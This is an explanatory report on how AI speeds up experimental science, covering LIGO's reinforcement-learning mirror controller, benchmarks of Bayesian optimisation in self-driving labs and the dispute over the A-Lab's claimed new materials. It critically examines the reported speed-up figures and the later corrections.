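Deep Loop Shaping designs the controller with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that fusion teams use for tokamaks. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a small neural network on a simulation fitted to measurements from the observatory in Livingston, Louisiana. The reward was the product of three scores, which measured how well the network limited the tilt, how little it pushed between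 8 and 30 hertz, and how little it pushed above 30 hertz. Because the scores were multiplied, a network couldn't make up for failing one requirement by excelling at another. The team also varied the ground vibrations and the strength of the instability between simulated runs.

### The tests at Livingston

In 2024 the trained networks took over one control loop at Livingston, the one for the tilt that is hardest to stabilise. The team published detailed measurements from two runs with different networks:

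| | August 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time shown under AI control | 55 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Control noise at 10–30 hertz, compared with the usual controller | About 4 times lower | About 30 times lower |
| Overall tilt error, compared with the usual controller | About 3 times higher | About 3 times higher |

The widely reported 30-fold reduction therefore comes from the shorter run, which cut the noise by up to 100 times in parts of the band. LIGO's release says the method quieted the mirrors' motions by 30 to 100 times, but this applies only to the noise that the controller adds in that band. The mirrors' overall tilt error rose to about 80 billionths of a radian, still well below the limit of 250. The network held the mirrors less steady at low frequencies, where LIGO didn't need the extra steadiness, and added much less noise at the frequencies where the signals are.

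The usual controller is also not the quietest possible, because LIGO's operators prefer a stable detector to a slightly quieter one. For a stronger comparison, the team calculated optimised conventional controllers. Some were about as quiet as the AI controller in simulation, but they reacted so aggressively to disturbances that the team considered them unfit for the observatory.

The new controller needs more work before routine use. Its output contains weak, irregular bursts of noise, which could cause false alarms once the detector becomes more sensitive. Buchli and colleagues can't yet estimate how much these would matter. They also have no mathematical guarantee that the network will stay stable, so they rely on simulated disturbances and on the Livingston tests, which total well over an hour. But LIGO has to operate for months, through storms and distant earthquakes. The team plans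 longer tests and wants to extend the method to other control loops. The abstract of a conference talk given after the tests, *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, still describes the mirror control in daily use as a source of harmful noise.

According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO*, designing one control loop by hand takes weeks to months, while training a network usually takes hours. That comparison excludes the time spent developing the method. The collaboration began around 2021, about three years before the first reported test at Livingston. Later controllers should take much less time to develop, provided engineers have an accurate model of the loop.

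The tests have not led to a reported detection that LIGO would otherwise have missed or made later. A quieter detector could still speed up research considerably, because the volume of space it surveys grows with the cube of its range. A 10% increase in range for some kind of merger would increase the volume by 33%, so LIGO would detect a year's worth of those mergers in about nine months. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) suggests that using the method on all the mirror control loops could add hundreds of detections a year. LIGO now finds a black hole merger about every three days, or roughly 120 a year, so this would at least double the rate. The projection is based on a test of one loop, and other noise could limit the gain.

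### Machine time, old software and new detectors

Both kinds of instrument have to stop normal operation for a test. LIGO engineers measure how the mirrors respond by shaking them slightly, which they can't do while the observatory is searching for signals. If they shake the mirrors too hard, the laser light stops resonating in the arms, and restoring the resonance takes 30 to 90 minutes. The laser also warms the mirrors, which change shape and take a few hours to settle. A careful calibration can therefore take much of a day, and its results drift when conditions change.

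An agent also needs a way to connect to the equipment. This was relatively easy at the Advanced Light Source, which runs on widely used control software and already had an organised list of its main channels. Many laboratory instruments are harder to connect. Du and colleagues mention some that depend on outdated software libraries or old versions of the Python programming language, and recommend a separate program to translate between each instrument and the agent. If a manufacturer keeps its control software closed, a laboratory may need the company's help to write that translator. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) calls for common standards for data quality and for installing and monitoring AI models before Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, uses AI routinely in its accelerators.

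AI can do less to shorten the construction of a new observatory, because workers will still have to build kilometres of vacuum tube and install the mirrors. Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist on the LIGO project, expects Deep Loop Shaping to help with LIGO-India and with larger detectors. The method could save time after construction, since LIGO's engineers needed years of gradual adjustment to reduce control noise at low frequencies.

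## How many experiments self-driving laboratories save

A chemistry laboratory may be able to run dozens of experiments a day, but it often has thousands of plausible ones to choose from. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues searched for the best of 4,500 possible formulations for a light-driven reaction by testing only 107 of them. Self-driving laboratories use robots to run more experiments, and most use Bayesian optimisation to choose which ones to run so that they need fewer.

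### Bayesian optimisation

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature and amount of catalyst that give the highest yield, meaning the most product from the same starting material. Bayesian optimisation goes through these steps:

1. The laboratory runs a few starting experiments, often at random settings.
2. The program fits a statistical model to the results. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar yields.
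3. For each untested setting, the model gives a predicted yield and an uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near past experiments and grows with distance from them.
4. The program scores each setting by how useful a test there would be, and the laboratory tests the one with the highest score.
5. The program adds the result to its data, refits the model and returns to step 3. It stops when the yield is high enough or the budget runs out.

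A common score is the expected improvement:

EI = average of max(0, y − y_best)

Here y_best is the best yield so far and y is the yield of the new test. The average weights each possible value of y by its probability under the model. A yield below y_best counts as zero improvement, because the chemist can still use the best known setting.

Suppose the best yield so far is 80%. The model predicts 81% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and 76% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 10. If the possible yields follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 1.1 points for A and 2.3 for B. The program therefore tests B, which will probably yield less than 80% but has a fair chance of yielding much more. If B yields only 74%, the uncertainty around it shrinks, and A is likely to have the higher expected improvement next time.

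The method can learn from few results, which suits slow or expensive experiments. But someone has to choose the variables, their limits and the quantity to maximise before the search begins.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

As a formula, the acceleration factor for a target result y is:

AF(y) = n_ref(y) / n_AI(y)

Here n_ref(y) is the number of experiments the reference search needs, and n_AI(y) is the number the tested search needs. The enhancement factor instead compares the best results of the two searches after the same number of experiments, n:

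EF(n) = y_AI(n) / y_ref(n)

In Li and colleagues' search, the best yield was 88%, while random sampling reached 75%. If random sampling also used 107 tests, the enhancement factor was 88/75, or 1.17. Even a perfect search would have scored only 1.33, because a yield can't exceed 100%. Adesiji and colleagues show that, in general, the enhancement factor over random sampling can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median one.

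The benefit of a high acceleration factor is easier to see in an example. Suppose a chemist will accept any setting in the top 1%. The chance that n random picks all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, so an even chance of success requires

0.99ⁿ = 1/2, or n = ln(1/2) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69

An acceleration factor of 6 cuts this to about 12 experiments. At one experiment a day, the search takes less than two weeks instead of almost ten.

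Running fewer experiments may not save time if the laboratory can run many at once. Randomly chosen experiments don't depend on one another's results, so 69 of them can run together on a 96-well plate. If each test takes a week, the random search finishes in one week, while 12 experiments that each depend on the last take 12 weeks. Bayesian optimisation can also choose experiments in batches, which saves time, but each choice is then based on fewer results.

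### The benchmark review

Adesiji and colleagues searched the Scopus database for publications that mention both "Bayesian optimization" and "benchmark", and found 4,245. Most of those from outside materials science tested programs on artificial problems. The team then searched for "self-driving lab" and examined all 111 results. Only about 40% of these studies measured their performance against a reference. The final set contained 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

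The best evidence for these factors comes from new experiments in which a team runs both the software-guided search and the reference search in the laboratory. This takes the most laboratory work, and the reference experiments may teach the team little else. Replaying old data requires no new experiments, because the program looks up each result in a table of past measurements, but it can only choose conditions that somebody has already tested. In one replay, Rohr and colleagues used measurements of 2,121 catalysts and found that software needed up to 20 times fewer experiments than random selection. Other teams use a computer model to supply the results.

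The review's table lists 33 acceleration factors. Of these, 7 come from new experiments, 19 from replayed data and 7 from simulation. In a preprint of the review, Adesiji and colleagues concluded that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling. However, the median of 6 covers several different references:

| Reference search | Factors listed | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
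| Random picks | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Grid or Latin hypercube | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| Human choices | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The median is 5 against random picking alone. The table lists only two of those 19 factors as coming from new experiments, and according to the review's text, one of those used Rohr and colleagues' existing data. The other comes from a search for a way to make gold nanoparticles. So there is good evidence that the software beats random picking on recorded data, but very little direct evidence of how many experiments it saves in a working laboratory.

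The factor also depends on the target. Gongora and colleagues searched for the toughest version of a small barrel-shaped structure and compared the software with a grid of 600 designs. The table lists this project twice, with a factor of 18 if the target is the best result from the grid and 56 if it is the best result the software found within a time budget.

Acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables. Trying ten values of one variable takes ten experiments, but trying every combination of ten values for four variables takes 10,000. An unguided search therefore soon becomes impractical as variables are added, while a model can learn which variables matter and direct experiments toward them. The factors still vary widely among problems with the same number of variables, ranging from 1.4 to 100 for problems with four.

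The enhancement factor is usually highest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four variables. After that, random picking slowly catches up. Adesiji and colleagues also simulated searches, in which a narrow peak took more experiments to find than a broad one. Noisy measurements sharply increased the number of experiments needed to find a narrow peak, so a better instrument might save more experiments there than a better algorithm.

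### Comparisons with people

Random picking is a poor substitute for a chemist, who wouldn't test solvents that don't dissolve the ingredients. The largest comparison with people was a computer game based on real laboratory results. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes the 2021 study, in which Shields and colleagues asked players to find the highest-yielding conditions for a reaction. Players chose the solvent, two other ingredients, the temperature and the concentration from 1,728 possible combinations. Adesiji and colleagues report that 50 experts played the game and that Shields's team ran the software 50 times for comparison.

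The experts' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the 15th the software was ahead on average. It consistently reached yields above 99% within the 100 experiments it was allowed. Within the first 50, it found the best conditions, which none of the experts did.

The advantage was smaller in a simpler problem. Nakayama and colleagues simulated a search for the best temperature for making a material. Experts needed 13 or 14 trials, and the software needed 10 with suitable settings. With a single variable, a person can plot the results and see roughly where the peak must be.

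Experts don't always beat random picking. The review's table includes a study of battery electrolytes in which random picking appears to have been 1.3 times as fast as human choice. In the same study, Bayesian optimisation was six times as fast as random picking. If both figures used the same target, Bayesian optimisation was about eight times as fast as human choice.

These tests gave people and software the same fixed list of options and a single number to maximise. This compares search skill fairly but leaves out much of what chemists do. In a real project, they might read about a better ingredient, notice an interesting by-product or decide that the reaction isn't worth pursuing.

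### Five weeks instead of 60

Huerta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The convergent laboratory*, report that a self-driving laboratory found a record-setting catalyst in 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. They cite Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*. Edward Sargent, a chemist at Northwestern University, co-wrote both papers.

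Kim and colleagues wanted a catalyst that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Each candidate contained one, two or three of 15 elements. A robot made 60 candidates in about 28 hours, and a rig with ten cells tested 30 in 2.1 hours, although analysing the gases they produced took about another day. The team calculates that the experimental process was 27 times faster than conventional work, on a measure that also counts human labour.

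The search began with 120 catalysts, covering every element alone and every pair in equal parts, and continued with five rounds of 30. Bayesian optimisation can settle too early on a moderately good region, so the team used a model that chemists could edit. The model adds up a separate curve for each property of a catalyst, such as whether it contains copper, and uses the total to classify the catalyst as promising or not. After each round, the chemists inspected the curves and redrew some to match what they had learned. In the fourth round, the edited model identified all ten of the best catalysts and wrongly flagged two others. The best catalyst overall, copper with 2% indium, came from the fifth round.

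In the original article, Kim and colleagues estimate that a conventional search would take about 34 weeks, not 60, for a laboratory that tests 12 catalysts a week and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose them in batches of six. They simulated this search rather than carrying it out, using a model trained on their own 300 measurements to supply the results. Huerta and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 60 weeks. With 34 weeks as the baseline, the speed-up falls from 12 times to about 7.

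The figure of five weeks also leaves out the starting set of experiments. The original article describes five rounds of experiments after a starting set of 120 catalysts, which was as large as four rounds. At 30 catalysts a week, the starting set would have added four weeks.

*Northwestern researcher Edward Sargent applies AI to accelerate energy science discovery* (2026) gives a still larger figure, describing the discovery process as about 165 times faster than conventional screening. It comes from the Trienens Institute, which Sargent directs. The 165 is a ratio of two scores that combine several measures, including throughput and human labour. Kim and colleagues attribute a factor of about 33 to the faster experiments and about 5 to the chemists' knowledge. The project itself was not 165 times faster, because that would have cut 34 weeks to about 35 hours. Five rounds could not have fitted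 into that time, since each round of 30 catalysts needed about 15 hours of robot work and 12 hours of drying.

The comparison is stronger than most in one respect, because the simulated conventional laboratory already uses Bayesian optimisation instead of choosing experiments at random. But the virtual catalysts come from a model trained partly on data that the edited search collected, which may favour that search. Testing both methods in the laboratory on a different reaction would be a much better test.

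### Colour mixing with a language model

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared Bayesian optimisation with a language model in real experiments. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, always to the same total volume, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The goal was to match a target mixture to within the instrument's measurement error. Each method had one attempt at each of three targets, with 48 mixtures per attempt.

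The researchers gave the language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the past results and a tool for running Python code, but didn't tell it that the problem involved colours. In every attempt, it began with equal parts of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. After that it fitted simple curves to the data and made small adjustments. It had access to software for Bayesian optimisation but never used it.

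| Target | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed by Claude Opus 5 | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | More than 4.4 |

The starting plan explains part of the difference. The Bayesian program chose its first 12 mixtures at random, while Claude matched two of the targets with fewer than 12. A Bayesian program could start with the same five mixtures as Claude. The data are also easy to fit with simple curves, because absorbance rises steadily with the amount of dye until the reading saturates. Catalyst data may be harder to fit, because a small change in composition can have a large effect. Qin and colleagues say that more experiments may be needed for a confident conclusion. Each method had one attempt per target, so luck could account for some of the gap.

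The robot needed about 4.5 minutes per mixture, while the Bayesian program took an average of 16 seconds to choose one and Claude took 19, so choosing instantly would have shortened each cycle by only about 6%. Claude reached the first target in about 48 minutes instead of 100 because it needed fewer mixtures. Its three attempts cost $20.83 in total.

The robot ran for more than 24 hours in total without human intervention. Two of the researchers co-founded Trilobio, which makes the robot, so they have an interest in showing that it is reliable, but no obvious interest in which planning method performs best.

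### From fewer experiments to an earlier product

Benchmarks usually start counting when the laboratory is ready to run, and Adesiji and colleagues note that they often omit the experiments needed to develop the system and set the limits of the search. In the earlier example, the software cut 69 days of experiments to 12, a saving of 57 days. If the automated set-up takes 90 days to build and test, the first project finishes 33 days later than a random search by hand. If a second project uses the same equipment and saves as much time, the laboratory is 24 days ahead overall. A laboratory that keeps changing its subject may never recover the set-up time.

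A successful search also solves only the problem that the researchers gave the software. Matching a colour means getting one number close enough to its target, but a commercial catalyst has to be active, durable, affordable and safe to make, and a search for activity alone may pick a material that fails on the rest. Some searches now cover more of these requirements. The Trienens Institute describes a related project on catalysts for splitting water. The team estimated how active each material would be, whether it could be made and how long it would last. After 379 experiments, it had seven materials with a better combination of activity and durability than earlier ones.

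The propylene catalyst shows how much work can remain after a successful search. Kim and colleagues made a batch 1,500 times larger by hand, yielding 20 grams, and tested it in a cell with 25 times the area of the originals. It performed steadily for 30 hours. The team's goal for practical use is more than 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous operation, and choosing candidates faster does not shorten such a test. Only 2% of the electric current went into making propylene. If such a catalyst needed ten more years of development, cutting the search from 34 weeks to 5 would shorten the whole project by about 5%.

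### The disavowed MIT preprint

One widely discussed preprint seemed to measure the effect of AI on the output of a whole industrial laboratory, which these benchmarks leave out. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the preprint's main claims were that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

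MIT disavowed the preprint in May 2025 after a confidential internal review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers acknowledged in a footnote, said nobody should rely on the preprint's findings in academic or public discussion. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at MIT.

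The figures are consistent with the plausible idea that a large gain in the laboratory shrinks on the way to finished products, but without trustworthy data they are not evidence for or against it. The disavowal removes what had looked like a direct measurement, though it doesn't show that AI fails to help industrial researchers. The benchmarks can't replace that measurement because they stop when a search reaches its target.

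A company could measure the effect by giving the software to randomly chosen teams and following their work. It would have to count the materials that pass validation and those that reach customers, since a team could propose many more candidates without producing any additional useful materials. The study would also have to run for years, because many materials would still be in development long after the search ended.

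## The A-Lab and the dispute over its new materials

In November 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley reported in Nature that robots and AI had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Outside chemists concluded that none of them was new, and in 2026 the team published a correction. Nobody disputed that the robots had mixed, heated and scanned the powders, but chemists disagreed about what the resulting materials were. They have to agree on what a laboratory has made before anyone can count the materials that pass validation, and for the A-Lab that question has taken far longer than the experiments did.

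### From a computed target to a powder

The A-Lab's target compounds come from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated energies for known and hypothetical compounds. A hypothetical compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. For the 2023 project, the team chose targets that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue with about 200,000 entries.

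The next step is a recipe, which specifies the starting powders and the furnace temperature. An abstract for a talk at the MACH Conference explains that the A-Lab uses text mining and machine learning to extract rules for this from published work. Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *The Precursor Genome*, describe what happens to the powders after that:

1. A dispenser weighs them into a plastic vial, to within 0.2% of the planned amounts.
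2. A mixer spins the vial for ten minutes with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls, producing a slurry.
3. The slurry dries in a crucible, and a robot arm moves the crucible to a furnace.
4. After cooling, a machine shakes the crucible with a ball inside to break up the product. The robots then sieve the powder and press it onto a disc.
5. An X-ray instrument scans the disc for eight minutes.
6. Software works out which compounds the powder contains.

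If the target is missing or scarce, the software picks a new recipe and the robots start again.

Heating takes most of the time. The furnace warms by 2 °C a minute up to 300 °C and by 5 °C a minute after that, so it takes 4.6 hours to reach 1,000 °C. The default in *Synthetic accessibility and sodium ion conductivity* (2025), another A-Lab project, was to hold the top temperature for 12 hours, and the furnace then has to cool. Better software may find a working recipe sooner, but each attempt still takes most of a day.

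The X-ray scan identifies compounds by the spacing of their atoms. Atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced planes, which reflect X-rays strongly only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between planes, and the instrument records the angle as 2θ. Each compound produces a pattern of peaks at particular angles and heights. In Rietveld refinement, an analyst proposes one or more crystal structures, calculates the pattern they would produce, and adjusts their dimensions and proportions until the calculation matches the measurement as closely as possible. A good match means the proposed structures could explain the pattern, but other structures might do so equally well.

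### The claim of 41 new materials

The A-Lab article appeared in the same issue of Nature as an article on GNoME, a Google DeepMind AI system that had predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. DeepMind researchers also worked on the A-Lab project. Together, the two articles suggested that AI could predict new materials and make them without a chemist. The A-Lab could test only a tiny sample of the predictions, since making 2.2 million materials at its reported pace would take about 2,500 years.

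The laboratory ran 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World (2024), and made 41 of its 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. With some human help, the number of targets made rose to 43. The laboratory ran about 360 experiments in total, or about six per target.

The A-Lab's standard for success was low. Leeman, Liu and colleagues point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that in seven of the 43 samples, the target made up less than half of the powder by the A-Lab's own analysis. In the other 36, the target only had to make up more than half. Chemists who report a new compound normally aim for a nearly pure sample, because impurities distort measurements of its composition and properties.

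### The outside chemists' critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X soon after publication. Leslie Schoop of Princeton got in touch, and the two led a review of all 43 materials, which appeared in the journal PRX Energy in March 2024. The reviewers had to recover the X-ray data from published plots, which lowered its quality, and they don't present their own fits as definitive. They found these problems among the 36 samples that the A-Lab had classed as full successes:

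| Problem | Samples affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement badly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, with large peaks left unexplained |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| There is no evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, which matches a compound from the 1980s |
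| The compound was already in the literature | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 |

Many samples had more than one problem, and only one of the 36 had none. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues could account for every obvious peak with four known substances. Two were barium compounds, which made up 65% of the powder. The rest was tin oxide and zirconium oxide, two of the starting materials, so about a third of the powder had apparently not reacted.

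The most common problem, affecting two-thirds of the samples, was a lack of evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted. Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, fixed positions, whereas in a disordered crystal of the same composition they share one set of positions at random, with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom on average.

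X-rays can tell these two crystals apart. The repeating unit measures 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the usual X-ray wavelength is 1.541 ångströms. Bragg's law therefore puts one peak of the ordered crystal at

2θ = 2 × arcsin(1.541 / (2 × 4.203)) = 21.1°

In the disordered crystal, the planes halfway between these are the same on average, so their reflections cancel the peak. The A-Lab's measurement has no peak at 21.1°.

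The size of the repeating unit also suggests what the powder was. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide dissolve in each other in any proportion, and the unit shrinks almost steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A value of 4.203 corresponds to a nickel share of

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

The recipe contained 25% nickel, so the sample was almost certainly a kind of mixed oxide that chemists have studied for many years.

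### Why the database made old compounds look new

The confusion began before the A-Lab mixed any powder. Standard quantum-mechanical calculations place one whole atom at each position in a crystal, so they can't easily describe disordered crystals, where a position might be three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel on average. The Materials Project therefore contains only ordered crystals, while the ICSD lists many real compounds as disordered. When a program compares the two databases, an ordered version of a known compound can look like a new material.

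Database energies usually also describe a crystal at absolute zero, whereas heat favours disorder. If two metals share positions at random, with a fraction x of one and 1 − x of the other, the free energy per metal atom changes by

ΔF = kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. For x = 1/4 at 1,000 °C, this is about −0.06 electronvolts. Unless the ordered arrangement saves more energy than that, the furnace will tend to produce the disordered one.

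Sometimes an X-ray scan can barely distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the tin and antimony ions in Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have 46 electrons each, so its predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a known disordered compound, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order would have added a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

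Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. Other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so the A-Lab did not discover them. The compounds are still good evidence that AI can predict materials that really exist, because GNoME's training data came from a 2021 copy of the ICSD.

Later prediction tools have run into the same difficulty. The talk abstract *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) gives the example of MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system. It proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new ordered compound, but the material chemists then made was disordered.

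### The reply and the correction

In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, responded on LinkedIn to the first criticisms with additional data and maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. A rough automatic analysis is reasonable for deciding which recipe to try next but is much weaker support for announcing dozens of new materials.

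The formal correction came more than two years after the article. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, made these changes:

- The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The revised text makes clear that "new" meant unknown to the prediction platform, and that other scientists may already have reported the materials.
- The team re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes.
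- The other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone, so the team removed them from the total.
- The team also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake. Leeman and colleagues had traced a disordered version of it to 1970.

If Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ is also removed from the list of targets, the corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. These are not the same 36 as in the critics' table, which left out samples that were less than half target material and included two that people had helped to make.

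The correction settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favour, because a compound missing from a database may have been in the literature for decades. The two sides still disagree widely about how many targets the A-Lab made. Reviewers for Nature checked the new analysis, which gives it more weight than the original automatic one. Part of the disagreement probably depends on whether a disordered crystal counts as the target. The powder for MgTi₂NiO₆, for example, fits a known disordered compound with the same proportions of magnesium, titanium and nickel. A chemist who cares only about composition and general structure could call it a success. But order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so a prediction about the ordered crystal may be wrong for the disordered one.

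### Measurements that would settle a material's identity

The main fault in the 2023 work was its validation. Leeman and colleagues praise the robotics and the choice of recipes, but argue that the A-Lab team looked only for evidence that the target had formed. It should also have tested whether known compounds, including the starting materials, explained the diffraction pattern just as well. A single fit score can't replace this comparison, because one small missing peak may rule out the predicted structure while barely changing the score.

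Other measurements could have resolved most of the doubtful cases:

| Question | Measurement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the compound contain all the expected elements? | Elemental analysis | Usually gives an average for the whole powder, so the sample must be nearly pure |
| Are the atoms ordered? | A careful X-ray scan, compared with both ordered and disordered models | Fails if the two patterns are almost identical |
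| Are two metals with similar numbers of electrons ordered? | Neutron diffraction | Needs a reactor or a large accelerator |
| What is the full crystal structure? | X-ray diffraction from a single crystal | Someone has to grow a suitable crystal |

Elemental analysis would have been useful for CaNi(PO₃)₄. Its predicted X-ray pattern is nearly the same as that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, a known compound without calcium, so the scan can't show whether any calcium entered the crystal. An earlier study of related phosphates used neutrons, which scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, to distinguish nickel from cobalt and zinc, and found that the metals were partially ordered.

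These tests are slow, but the A-Lab wouldn't need them for all 360 experiments. It could use quick X-ray scans to choose recipes and keep the slower tests for the few dozen materials its researchers wanted to announce. Even that could take people much longer than 17 days. Leeman and colleagues warn that if human analysis sets the pace, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

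### People in the loop in 2026

The A-Lab's newer work relies on much more human checking. For *The Precursor Genome*, the laboratory heated all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 common starting powders. Software now searches databases of known compounds for the combination that best explains each scan. This addresses one of the main criticisms, although the scans still begin at 10°. Two experts then scored each of the 1,351 scans independently, and a third decided when they disagreed, for a total of at least 2,700 human judgements.

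The laboratory has also begun to optimise useful materials. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (Rendy, Fei and colleagues, September 2026) describes a search for solids that conduct sodium ions and might replace the liquid in a battery. After each trial, the software moved away from compositions that had produced impurities. One early sample was about 53% target material by weight, and the next attempt, with much less germanium, gave a single compound. The search found 18 promising compositions in 78 trials, although the automatic analysis sometimes missed minor impurities.

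The best of these had a conductivity of 3.96 millisiemens per centimetre inside its grains but only 0.7 through the whole pellet. Most of the resistance was therefore at the boundaries between grains, where better processing might reduce it. These are laboratory measurements, and a battery maker would also need to know how the material behaves in a complete cell over many charges.

A second version of the laboratory works inside a sealed nitrogen chamber, for materials that air would spoil. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, used it to look for lithium conductors with the spinel crystal structure. One of the best samples consistently contained 15% to 30% of another compound already known to conduct well. After 352 samples, the team suspected that this impurity caused the high conductivity. Misidentifying a powder can therefore lead a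 search towards the wrong material, even when novelty doesn't matter. The AI agents that planned the experiments often attributed their results to the ordering of metal atoms, which no instrument in the laboratory could test.

### "Roughly 100 times" a person's speed

Scientific American reports that the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but gives no basis for the figure. It can't be the speedup for a single sample, because powder takes as long to react in a robot's furnace as in one run by a person. If the A-Lab needs a day per sample, a 100-fold speedup would mean that a person needs more than three months.

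The 100-fold figure makes more sense as a comparison of throughput. At 21 experiments a day, the A-Lab would be 100 times faster than a person who finishes one about every five days. That might describe a student who makes one sample at a time and has other work to do. The A-Lab would be only 3.5 times faster than a chemist who prepared a batch of six every day.

Heating limits the sealed laboratory's throughput. An average heating cycle takes 21 hours, while weighing takes about 19 minutes per sample, mixing 20, and grinding and preparation for the X-ray scan 37. Two furnaces hold six samples each, provided that all six need the same heating programme, so the laboratory could process at most about 14 samples a day. It averaged 6.6 over 53 days. More furnaces would raise the limit without any improvement in AI. People still seal each X-ray sample with plastic film and carry it to an instrument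 outside the chamber. Fei and colleagues say they could automate everything, but chose not to because of cost, reliability and flexibility.

### Overnight failures and the new furnace

Small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If each of 19 robotic steps works 99% of the time, the whole procedure runs without a fault only 83% of the time. Jammed racks, spills and empty powder containers still stop the A-Lab at night until somebody responds to the alert. The delay depends on where the fault occurs. A jam at the mixing station may cause no delay if the furnaces are already full, but a jam just before loading can leave them empty until morning. Some samples are also unsuitable for the robots. In *The Precursor Genome*, 35 of the 1,035 samples did not yield a powder the laboratory could analyse, some because they had turned liquid or clay-like.

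Software may eventually handle more of these faults. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system at the University of Toronto that returns control to an AI agent when the conditions for a robotic step are no longer met. After researchers approved the plan, the system completed a 96-sample experiment with 19 robotic stages. One experiment isn't enough to estimate how often such a system would need help, and an agent can't refill a container or replace a broken part unless a robot can reach it.

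A new furnace, which the A-Lab was installing in mid-2026, could save more time by reducing the number of heating runs. Researchers currently see a powder before and after heating but not the reactions in between. The furnace is meant to track those reactions as they happen and let the software change the experiment during a run.

The pairs of starting powders show why this would help. Chemists often choose a furnace temperature with Tammann's rule, which puts the start of a reaction at two-thirds of the lower melting point. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) found that only 25% of the pairs reacted with each other at temperatures based on the rule. That understates how well the rule works in normal use, because the laboratory rounded each temperature down to the nearest 100 °C and held it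 for only an hour. A statistical model trained partly on these results cut the average error from 131 °C to 88 °C in a test on 26 other reactions.

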